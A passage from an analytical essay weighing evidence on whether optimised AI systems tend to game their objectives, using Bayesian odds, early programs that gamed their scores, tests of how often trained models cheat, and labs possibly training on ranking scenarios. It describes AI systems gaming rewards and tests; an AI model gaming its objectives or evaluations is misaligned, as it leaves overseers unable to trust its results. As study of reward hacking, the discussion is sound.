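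The same arithmetic shows how the tests affect the weight of the old evidence. Let G again be the statement that optimising a proxy hard separates it from the goal. In the earlier example, the three bodies of old fact had a combined ratio of 1.72 for the tendency claim, and proof of G would have had a ratio of 1.9. Suppose the tests prove G. For a person who learned of the tests first, that proof multiplies her odds by the full 1.9, and the old facts then add nothing through G. For a person who had already counted the old facts, it multiplies her odds by only 1.9/1.72, or about 1.1, which raises her credence from 0.30 to 0.32. The rates and the training experiments may move either person's credence further, up or down, because they are evidence about AI systems that G doesn't cover.

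### What the old facts still add

The early programs that gamed their objectives no longer help to estimate how often modern systems cheat, since tests on trained models measure this far better. They still help explain why systems cheat. Sims's falling creatures and the circling bicycle were developed without any human writing, so "human drives" cannot be the reason they gamed their objectives. Searching for high scores was enough to produce this behavior, so removing bad examples from a model's training text may not be enough to prevent it.

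Human evolution has lost more of its value as evidence. Humans used to be the standard example of an agent that understands the criterion that shaped it but doesn't adopt it. Models that can describe what their users want and then do something else are not quite the same, because they may be following their training criterion very closely. But the experiments on inoculation prompting provide evidence about how reward shapes a model's wider behaviour, and unlike evolution, they involve gradient descent. Evolution still provides an example of a species that became able to defeat the purpose its drives once served, long after those drives had formed. No test on today's models covers a change that large, so the example still adds some evidence, though only a little, because it is a single case with a known rival explanation.

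Evidence about gamed metrics may have become more relevant in one respect. Public rankings now compare how often companies' models cheat, and the companies have commercial reasons to want a low rate. That makes the rate a target for the people who train the models. They work in institutions with their own interests, as teachers in Chicago and hospital managers in England did, so the older evidence applies to them directly. It gives reason to expect that some low rates will reflect training on the ranking's own scenarios, and that others will be real, as some of the shorter waiting times were.
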